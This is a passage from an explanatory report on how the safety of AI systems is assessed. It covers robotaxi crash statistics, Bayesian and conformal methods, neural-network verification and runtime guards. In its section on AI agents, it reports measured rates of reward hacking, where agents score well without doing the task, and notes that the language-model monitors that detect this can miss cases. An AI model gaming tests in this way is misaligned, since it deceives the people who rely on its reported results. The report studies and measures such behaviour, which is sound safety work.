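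Waymo chooses the method and supplies the mileage, so an independent check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. At the time, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US government, whereas people often don't report a dented bumper. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a ratio of 0.32 (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.40).

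The detailed results are less uniform. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but on very few miles. Three crashes involved cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human one. Waymo's newer and larger record has 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, which is strong evidence that Waymo has fewer such crashes.

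Critics can raise several objections to these comparisons:

- Many of the cars were empty. Nobody was inside in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes.
- The cars may drive on easier roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones. Waymo's adjustment for neighbourhood should remove some of this difference. It does not correct for time of day, and its cities have hardly any snow.
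- The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat.
- The record combines many versions of the software, so it does not show that the latest one is as good as its predecessors.

None of these objections seems large enough to cancel an 82 percent reduction. The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries in these cities is strong, but it does not apply to other companies' cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues could do so only for Waymo.

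The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but they would have expected only about 1.1 at the human rate in the same areas. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to report on deaths separately. A newspaper report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a later crash, in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit the rider and drove off. The software may have done nothing wrong, but Kalra and Paddock's calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

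### Using what engineers already know

The figure of 275 million miles is calculated as if engineers knew nothing about the car before it drives. In practice they have simulations, design reviews and experience with similar systems, and Bayesian inference can use this evidence. But it normally needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has grounds for such a detailed prior, and when testing produces few or no failures, its arbitrary details can determine the result.

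*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial prior. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a limited belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the car after testing, and reports that level of confidence.

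If nobody dies in testing, the worst prior is easy to describe. It puts 90 percent of the probability on exactly a hundredth of the human rate. It puts the other 10 percent just above the human rate, where the car fails the requirement but testing is least likely to expose it. If p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it, the odds that the car meets the requirement after n miles without a death are

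(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n(p − ε)).

A confidence of 95 percent requires odds of 19 to 1. Solving for n gives ln(19/9) / (p − ε), or about 69 million miles, a quarter of the original distance.

The reduction in miles depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who is 50 percent sure needs 273 million miles, so the prior brings almost no benefit. One who is 10 percent sure needs 476 million. If the lowest possible death rate is 10^-15 per mile, an example from Zhao and colleagues, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. Under the worst prior, a car that met its engineering goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car did not meet it.

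An assessor therefore needs a good reason for the 90 percent prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Verification is harder when the subsystem has to recognise a pedestrian first. For the aviation target, the same prior reduces 342,000 years to about 86,000, which is still impractically long.

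The records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, the assessor has to guess which failure occurred. They prove that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such a log can be dangerously optimistic. They also describe "confidence bootstrapping", a term from Bishop and colleagues for a way to limit the danger while evidence is scarce. A company starts with a small deployment and expands it only as safe operation justifies more confidence. Members of the public still bear some of the risk while the company collects its data.

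### Guarantees for individual predictions

*Conformal prediction* attaches a margin of error to each output, whereas the evidence so far has concerned how often a system fails. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005) sets out the method, which works with any model, including a neural network that nobody understands.

Suppose the detector also estimates how far away each pedestrian is. The makers collect 999 new encounters in which they know the true distance, and rank the detector's errors from smallest to largest. The 950th error is 2.1 metres. From then on, the system reports each estimate plus or minus 2.1 metres, and this range will contain the true distance at least 95 percent of the time.

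If the next encounter comes from the same source as the 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the smallest 950. The same method works for labels, where the system outputs a set, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that contains the right answer with the chosen probability.

This guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the encounters, including the new one, would not change their joint probability. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, but it still fails when the detector moves to another city or when winter arrives. It also fails for consecutive frames of a video. A poor model can meet the guarantee with ranges too wide to be useful, such as plus or minus 30 metres.

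Even when the assumption holds, the 95 percent is an average over everyone the car meets. If wheelchair users are 2 percent of pedestrians, the system could give a correct range for 97 percent of other people and for no wheelchair users, and still reach 95 percent overall. The makers can fix this by ranking the errors for wheelchair users separately, which takes at least 19 examples for a 95 percent guarantee and many more for a stable one. Somebody also has to identify wheelchair users when the system is in use. Guaranteeing 95 percent for every individual case is impractical. Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Non-Parametric Regression*, proved that any method that does so for continuous inputs, without further assumptions about the data, must give ranges of infinite expected length.

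Conformal prediction also needs huge amounts of data to guarantee very high reliability. To guarantee a useful range that is wrong at most once in a million times, developers need at least 999,999 examples with known answers.

### AI agents

The evidence for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, is at a much earlier stage. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of agents' failures. One of its tests measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well without doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 percent of runs over 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

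Most cheating of this kind is far less serious than a plane crash, so a target of one in a billion would make no sense. But the best result, 0.8 percent, is eight times the rate of 1 in 1,000 per hour that aviation allows for minor failures, if each run counts as an hour. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent with 50 opportunities a day and a 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each would cheat at least once on about one day in three.

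Measured rates of cheating are also less certain than a crash count, because cheating has to be detected before it can be counted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to check agents' reasoning and actions for cheating in its own tests. Since this monitor can miss cases, the institute treats its rates as lower bounds.

Testing on 25 scenarios can reveal large differences between models, but it cannot show that cheating is rare. If an agent completed 25 independent scenarios once each without cheating, its true rate could still be as high as 11 percent. Repeating the same scenarios would give a more precise rate for those scenarios, but not for the other work agents do. To show that an agent cheats less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need 3 million runs without cheating on tasks that resemble its users' work, and would have to finish them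 before replacing the model.

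## Can a mathematical proof show that a neural network is safe?

No feasible amount of testing can show that a network fails less than once in a billion hours. A mathematical proof doesn't have this limit, because it can cover every input in a range at once, including inputs that nobody has tried. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs about neural networks. A verifier can show that a network has a stated property, but most of the properties researchers can state exactly are much weaker than safety.

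### What a verifier proves

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. It can output "proved", "refuted" (usually with a counterexample, an input for which the property fails) or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved holds, and *complete* if it proves every property that holds.

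Neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone, because a program can be sound by always outputting "unknown" or complete by always outputting "proved". Soundness matters more for safety, since an unsound verifier may approve a dangerous network, while an incomplete one may fail to approve a good one.

The property that researchers check most often is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. Suppose a network gives an image x a score f_k(x) for each possible label k, and that its highest score for a certain image x* is for the label p, "pedestrian". The network is locally robust at x* with radius ε if

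for every image x with |x_i − x*_i| ≤ ε for all i, f_p(x) > f_k(x) for every label k other than p.

Here x_i is one of the numbers that make up the image, such as the amount of red in one pixel. Digital images usually store these numbers in steps from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each number change by up to two steps in either direction. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 such numbers, which allows up to 5^3072 different images, a figure with 2,148 digits. A single proof can cover all of these images, which are far too many to test one by one.

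### Bounds and cases

The simplest verifiers calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Most of the networks they examine use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider a tiny network that computes

y = relu(x) − relu(x)

for x between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0. A verifier that uses *interval bound propagation* works out the range of each step from the ranges of the steps before it. Each relu(x) lies in [0, 1]. The smallest difference between two numbers in that range is 0 − 1 and the largest is 1 − 0, so the verifier concludes that y lies in [−1, 1]. This is true but far too loose, because the calculation ignores the fact that both terms come from the same x. In a deep network the looseness can build up from layer to layer.

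Suppose the goal is to prove that y never exceeds 0.15. The range [−1, 1] is too wide to prove this, but the verifier can cut the range of x into ten pieces. For x between 0.3 and 0.4, both terms lie in [0.3, 0.4], so y lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The other nine pieces give the same range for y, which proves the property. This method is called *branch-and-bound*. The verifier calculates a bound and, if it is too loose, splits the problem and bounds each part separately.

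Dividing each input's range into pieces works well when there are few inputs. Ten pieces per input makes 100,000 combinations for five inputs, but 10^3072 for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. Verifiers for image networks therefore need tighter bounds, and they usually split on the neurons rather than the inputs.

To get tighter bounds, a verifier can keep track of how each value depends on x. For x in [0, 1], relu(x) is just x, so y = x − x = 0 without any splitting. If x can also be negative, say in [−1, 1], relu(x) has a kink at zero, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The line (x + 1)/2 is never below relu(x) in this range, and the line αx is never above it, for any α between 0 and 1. This means that y is at most

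(x + 1)/2 − αx.

If α is 0 or 1, this expression can reach 1, which is no better than the interval method. If α is 1/2, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1/2. When the best α still gives too loose a bound, the verifier splits the problem into two cases at the kink. If x is at least 0, both terms equal x, and if x is at most 0, both terms are 0. In both cases y = 0, so splitting gives the exact answer.

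Every ReLU neuron has these two cases, so a network with n such neurons can require up to 2^n cases. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the bounds often rule out one of a neuron's two cases. In the paper's experiments, once the verifier had split on about 10 percent of the neurons, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

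### Networks that steer aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a system in development that tells drones how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 neurons. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft, and it scores five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses which network to use based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft could be at the same height.

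Engineers can write exact properties for these networks because the inputs are physical quantities. One property is that the network must advise a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked it on. They also proved that one network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

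The researchers also found counterexamples. One property required that "no turn needed" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which the verifier reached an answer. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The attempt to find a proof was still useful because it exposed a badly chosen requirement.

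Verifiers have become much faster since then. In 2017, checking one of the ten properties took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on four more. In 2026, three verifiers solved 186 ACAS Xu problems based on the same ten properties, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and refuted it in the other 47.

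### The 2026 competition

Those results come from an annual contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. The organisers ran 13 verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The main track had 3,373 problems:

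| Verifier, in order of final rank | Problems solved | Wrong answers or invalid counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

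The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with straight-line bounds. It automatically tunes slopes like the α in the example above. The β refers to its method for including the splits in the bounds. It runs on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once.

The last column mixes two kinds of error. A verifier lost points for reporting a false property as proved, and also for reporting a property as refuted without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out, an error that would not lead anyone to approve a bad network.

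The column can also miss false claims of "proved", which are the more dangerous kind of error. For most problems, nobody knows the right answer, so the organisers can catch a false "proved" only if another verifier finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 problems about image networks, ACT reported all 200 as proved, while the winner proved 123. The designers of that set had removed the cases where they could find counterexamples. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong, and the score doesn't show which. Other sets are designed to catch such errors, and the winner's only wrong answer came on one with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

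The networks ranged from about 100 adjustable numbers, in an artificial set that tests the verifiers, to 138 million for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, but most networks in the contest were far smaller. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as modern language models, had only about 70,000 adjustable numbers and labelled roughly 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. Another set of problems involved sentences, such as users asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turned each sentence into numbers and a small network classified them, but the verifiers examined only the small network.

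The closest thing to the pedestrian detector was a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector. It had a much smaller network in place of YOLO's main part and used images reduced to 52 by 52 pixels. The task was to prove that at least one box would still find the object after any small change to the pixels, and the winner did so in 66 of 72 cases.

### The cost of being provable

A network has to be robust before anyone can prove that it is, and ordinary training doesn't ensure robustness. Developers can use *certified training*, which rewards a network for good bounds as well as correct answers. They then measure its *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove local robustness.

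Ladner and colleagues include results for some of the best networks of this kind, each tested on 10,000 images. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes:

| Images and radius | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

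In the top row, 17.5 percent of the images have a correct label but no proof that the network would still label them correctly after a tiny change. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58 percent of all the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each, so it probably found counterexamples for most of the rest of the 17.5 percent.

A wider version of the network got 85.37 percent of the images right, but its certified accuracy fell to 60.28 percent, and the verifier ran out of time on more than twice the share of images. Developers may therefore have to choose between a network that performs better on average and one they can prove more about. For a pedestrian detector, gaining a few points of certified accuracy would not justify missing many more people.

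### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

Most verifiers reason about an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish *theoretical soundness*, where a verifier's proofs are correct for the ideal network, from *practical soundness*, where they are correct for the network as it runs on a real machine.

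Their example uses the standard 64-bit format for numbers, which cannot represent every whole number above 2^53. In the rounding mode they use, the result of 2^53 + 1 becomes 2^53. A computer that works from left to right therefore gets

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic both answers are 1. The number format also affects the result, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

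A neuron may add up thousands of numbers, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many images the computer handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can even change from one run to the next. A verifier calculates its bounds in its own order, so the running network's output can fall outside them. Szász and colleagues proved that this can happen with the standard bounding methods.

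They also designed networks to demonstrate the problem. One classified 98.11 percent of handwritten digits correctly in one number format and 0.11 percent in the other. Each of the eight verifiers they tested failed on at least two of these networks. One of those verifiers was β-CROWN, which is part of the method behind the 2026 winner.

Such extreme behaviour is unlikely to arise by accident, but smaller errors also occur in networks that nobody designed to mislead. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained image classifiers to be robust and checked them with a complete verifier. They then found images that the classifiers got wrong, although the verifier had ruled out such errors. Individual operations can also lose properties that they have in exact arithmetic. Softsign, a smooth function that some networks use instead of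 ReLU, should never decrease as its input grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

The competition's organisers also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's constraints by a tiny amount, so one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required each counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs.

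Engineers can close much of this gap if they control the machine. Szász and colleagues showed that interval bounds are valid for the running network if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding and order of operations as the network, and these never change. This is realistic for a dedicated computer in a drone or car, but much harder on shared servers, where the operator may change the hardware or software at any time.

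### From a proved property to a safe outcome

Even a correct proof about the running network may be weak evidence that aircraft won't collide. The ACAS Xu properties concern a single piece of advice, but a real encounter lasts a minute or more, and the system gives new advice every second as the aircraft turns and the situation changes.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They assumed conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice, and another aircraft that flies in a straight line at constant speed. They started from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other, and worked backwards to see whether a normal encounter could lead to one. They rounded the inputs to a grid so that they only had to run the networks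 on a finite number of cases.

The researchers usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. When they replayed these encounters with the original networks, without the rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back in. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the other aircraft had passed directly behind the drone, where a small change in direction makes the numerical value of the angle jump from −π to π. The researchers suspect that this jump caused the failure.

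Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same height. When the height difference was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none.

Safety could be proved only under narrower conditions. If the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), the version with rounded inputs never has a near-collision under the proof's assumptions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The original system has a counterexample at 964 feet per second. ACAS Xu is supposed to work from 100 feet per second, so the proof covers only a small part of its intended use.

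These networks were an early prototype. The work shows proof at its most useful, since it revealed dangerous behaviour and identified conditions under which a version of the system avoids it. The analysis was possible because engineers can define a collision between two aircraft with a few numbers. The pedestrian detector is harder to verify because nobody can write a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one.

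Local robustness avoids the need for that formula by starting from an image that a person has already labelled, but the proof covers only images very close to that one. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerned a camera that moves slightly in a room, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers that distance in about a millionth of a second. An image of a new street, or of the same street in the rain, will almost certainly differ too much from every labelled image for the proofs to cover it. Testers could therefore prove local robustness for all their test images and still have no guarantee about how the network will respond to the next person who steps off the kerb.

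### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of proof, to guarantee what an AI system does to the world and not only how a network's output depends on its input. Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a probability instead of a certainty.

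For an automated car, the specification could limit the probability that the car hits anyone. It could describe people by their positions and movements, so it wouldn't need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. However, the car gets those positions only through its camera, so the world model would have to describe which images the camera produces when a person is on the road. This moves the formula relating pedestrians to pixels, which nobody can write, from the specification to the world model.

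Critics focus on the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof can only be about symbols, so its guarantees about the physical world can be no more reliable than the model it is based on. Dickson also doubts that anyone can build sufficiently detailed models of the most serious threats or collect the measurements those models would need.

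This objection applies to all engineering. Bridge designers also rely on models, and they deal with errors by assuming heavier loads than they expect. The same approach works for some AI systems. Engineers do not have to predict where a pedestrian will walk if they can assume a maximum speed and plan for every possible path. But a model that is too cautious makes the proof impossible. If the model assumes that any pedestrian may jump in front of the car at any time, no moving car can be proved safe. The model therefore has to include how likely people are to do this, and engineers can only learn that from data. Dickson's argument is much stronger for threats such as an AI system that manipulates people, because no agreed model of them exists.

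If the world model is built with machine learning, it also needs to be assured. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a learned world model is safe. Errors in what the model observes, remembers or predicts can lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the model is updated.

More modest versions of the idea are making progress. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several, including building systems from small verified components and turning parts of what a network has learned into ordinary code that engineers can verify. It also describes a limit of the second method, which is that a physicist could write a program for steering a rocket but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother. The same limit probably applies to detecting pedestrians,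 which is much more like recognising a face than steering a rocket.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proof with testing. In its main example, a car must brake before it gets too close to the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser sensor, and a camera with a neural network. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's maker does so if there is no rain or snow, but the camera system has no guarantee. The software uses the median of the three measurements, which is within a metre of the truth if two of them are, however wrong the third may be.

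The researchers can therefore prove that the car measures the distance accurately whenever both guarantees apply, without verifying the network. They test the remaining conditions in simulation and combine the results into one probability. This gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. The result holds only if the sensor makers' guarantees are true and real traffic resembles the simulated traffic.

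### When AI writes the proofs

Engineers rarely used formal proofs in the past, partly because the proofs took scarce experts many hours to write. AI systems can now do much of this work. ScenicProver accepts proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so engineers do not have to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof. Reducing the work required from experts could make it practical to verify much more of the conventional software around a network, and to verify it again after every change.

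AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers spent two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. It solved almost as many problems as the winner and had no recorded wrong answers. But when Vibecheck outputs "proved", the user has to trust its code, whereas a proof in Lean can be checked without trusting the program that produced it. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This would be especially valuable for verifiers whose code no person has read closely.

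A better prover cannot prove a false property. In one set of competition problems, the properties to be proved were that networks would still recognise traffic signs after small changes to the image. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties and proved none. A more capable AI system might settle the other nine, but the 36 are false for these networks, so developers would need different networks to satisfy them.

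An automatic check also does not show that the theorem is the right one. Suppose an AI system writes both the theorem and the proof for an emergency brake, and the theorem assumes that the road is dry and that the car ahead never brakes hard. Even if the proof is correct, the car may still crash on a wet road. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the proof will still pass the check. Someone who understands driving therefore has to read the theorem and compare it with what the brake must do. Engineers also need real-world evidence for the assumptions. An AI system can prove that the median is accurate when the radar and the laser sensor are, but engineers still have to test the radar in traffic to learn whether it is as accurate as its maker promises.

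## Can safeguards around an untrusted model make the whole system safe?

When engineers cannot show by testing or proof that a network is safe enough, they can add a *guard*, a separate part of the system that checks the network while it runs and can override or stop it. Guards can make a system much safer than the model inside it, but only if they can recognise danger without relying on that model. Engineers design these guards to catch mistakes, and a model that tried to evade them would be a different and harder problem.

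### The Simplex design

The best-known arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on critical equipment. A high-performance controller, now often a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple backup controller performs less well, but engineers can show that it is safe. A guard monitors the system and switches to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm.

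Suppose a learned controller drives a shuttle at 10 metres per second towards a closed barrier. The backup only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop the shuttle. A guard that switched to the backup only when the barrier was 10 metres away would act too late. If the guard checks ten times a second, and the backup can take another tenth of a second to respond, the learned controller may stay in charge for 0.2 seconds after a check. In that time it might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle's maximum. The shuttle would travel 2.06 metres and reach 10.6 metres per second, from which it needs 11.24 metres to stop. The guard therefore has to switch if a check finds the barrier less than 13.3 metres away.

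Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, turned this reasoning into a general method and used it on drones. At each check, the guard works out every state that the system could reach within two checking periods, whatever the learned controller does. If any of those states is outside the safe set, the guard switches. Engineers have to prove three things:

- The guard and both controllers always run on time.
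- If the system is in the safe set, the backup will keep it there indefinitely.
- When the guard hands control back, no possible command can take the system out of the safe set within two checking periods.

If all three hold, and the system starts in a suitable state, it never leaves the safe set. The proof depends only on which commands the learned controller can give, so it applies equally to a network with billions of weights and a random number generator.

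Under the second condition, the safe set can include only states from which the backup can recover. A shuttle one metre from the barrier at full speed has not hit anything yet, but its state is not safe because the backup can no longer prevent a collision. Engineers have to estimate which states are recoverable. If the estimate is too generous, the guard switches to the backup too late, and if it is too cautious, the guard keeps interrupting the controller unnecessarily.

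*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional design, in which the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. Newer versions hand control back, but only after the system has moved well inside the safe set, so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly at its edge. Another option is *shielding*, in which the guard blocks or changes individual dangerous commands and leaves the learned controller in charge.

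*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Simplex system built around a small neural network that balances a pole on a rotating arm. The guard combines the angles and speeds of the pole and arm into one number that indicates how close the system is to a state the backup could not recover from. The guard switches to the backup when this number reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. It also switches to the backup if the network's commands arrive late. After a strong push, the network began to lose control of the pole, and the backup regained it.

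The researchers left out the look-ahead because the computer had too little time for it. They relied instead on a cautious estimate of what the backup could recover from, and in extensive experiments they never saw the failure that the look-ahead is meant to prevent. These results are encouraging, but the proof does not apply without the look-ahead. The timing was also tight, since the controller had to act every 4 milliseconds and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds.

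Simplex works best when the backup has an obvious safe action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. A car can usually brake, although stopping suddenly on a motorway creates its own hazard.

### Correcting every known error

Engineers can do even better with a complete specification, such as the table of collision-avoidance advice that the ACAS Xu networks learned to imitate. A *Safety Net* keeps the network and adds a smaller table of the network's mistakes.

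*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, applied this to two simplified systems of the same family, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. The researchers trained the networks on every entry in the original tables. They then ran the networks on every entry and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, the system checks these stored answers first and runs the network only if it finds no match.

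| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the original tables | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system matches the specification in every listed situation. A worse network makes the table of mistakes longer but doesn't make the system less safe. The network is meant to memorise its training data, which are the whole specification, so the usual concern about memorisation doesn't apply.

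The memory savings are less convincing. The researchers compare their systems with a table-based ACAS X, which needs at least 4 GiB but covers far more situations. Their simplified systems have so few possible answers that one byte can store the advice for each situation. A plain list of that advice in a fixed order would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, in each case less than the Safety Net as built. The researchers estimate that better encoding would shrink the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB. The full ACAS Xu has thousands of times more situations, and nobody has shown how large its table of mistakes would be.

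The guarantee also applies only to the listed situations, which form a grid, but real aircraft can be between grid points. The Safety Net rounds each situation to the nearest point. The turning system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 10,000 feet away, that shifts its apparent position by about 785 feet, more than the 500 feet that counts as a near-collision. The advice may still be good, but the check at the grid points does not prove it. The original tables instead blended the values of neighbouring points.

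An earlier Safety Net by Damour and colleagues (2021) used verifiers to compare the network with the table over whole regions instead of single points. This covers the gaps between points, but the researchers did it only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Both versions would reproduce any flaw in the original table.

### When the guard has to recognise a pedestrian

The pedestrian detector has no table of right answers, so nobody can list its mistakes in advance. A Simplex guard would also need to know where the pedestrians are. If it gets their positions from the detector, it can't account for anyone the detector missed when it calculates a safe distance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that any reasoning based on a learned representation of the world can be formally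 correct about that representation and still be wrong about the world.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate guards that need no machine learning from guards that do. A drone confined to a block of airspace can have a guard without machine learning, because conventional navigation can locate the drone and conventional guidance can turn it back. Sometimes engineers can change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a shuttle bus its own track. On a shared street, a guard without machine learning can do little more than detect a solid object ahead and brake. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes, some of which use machine learning, were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

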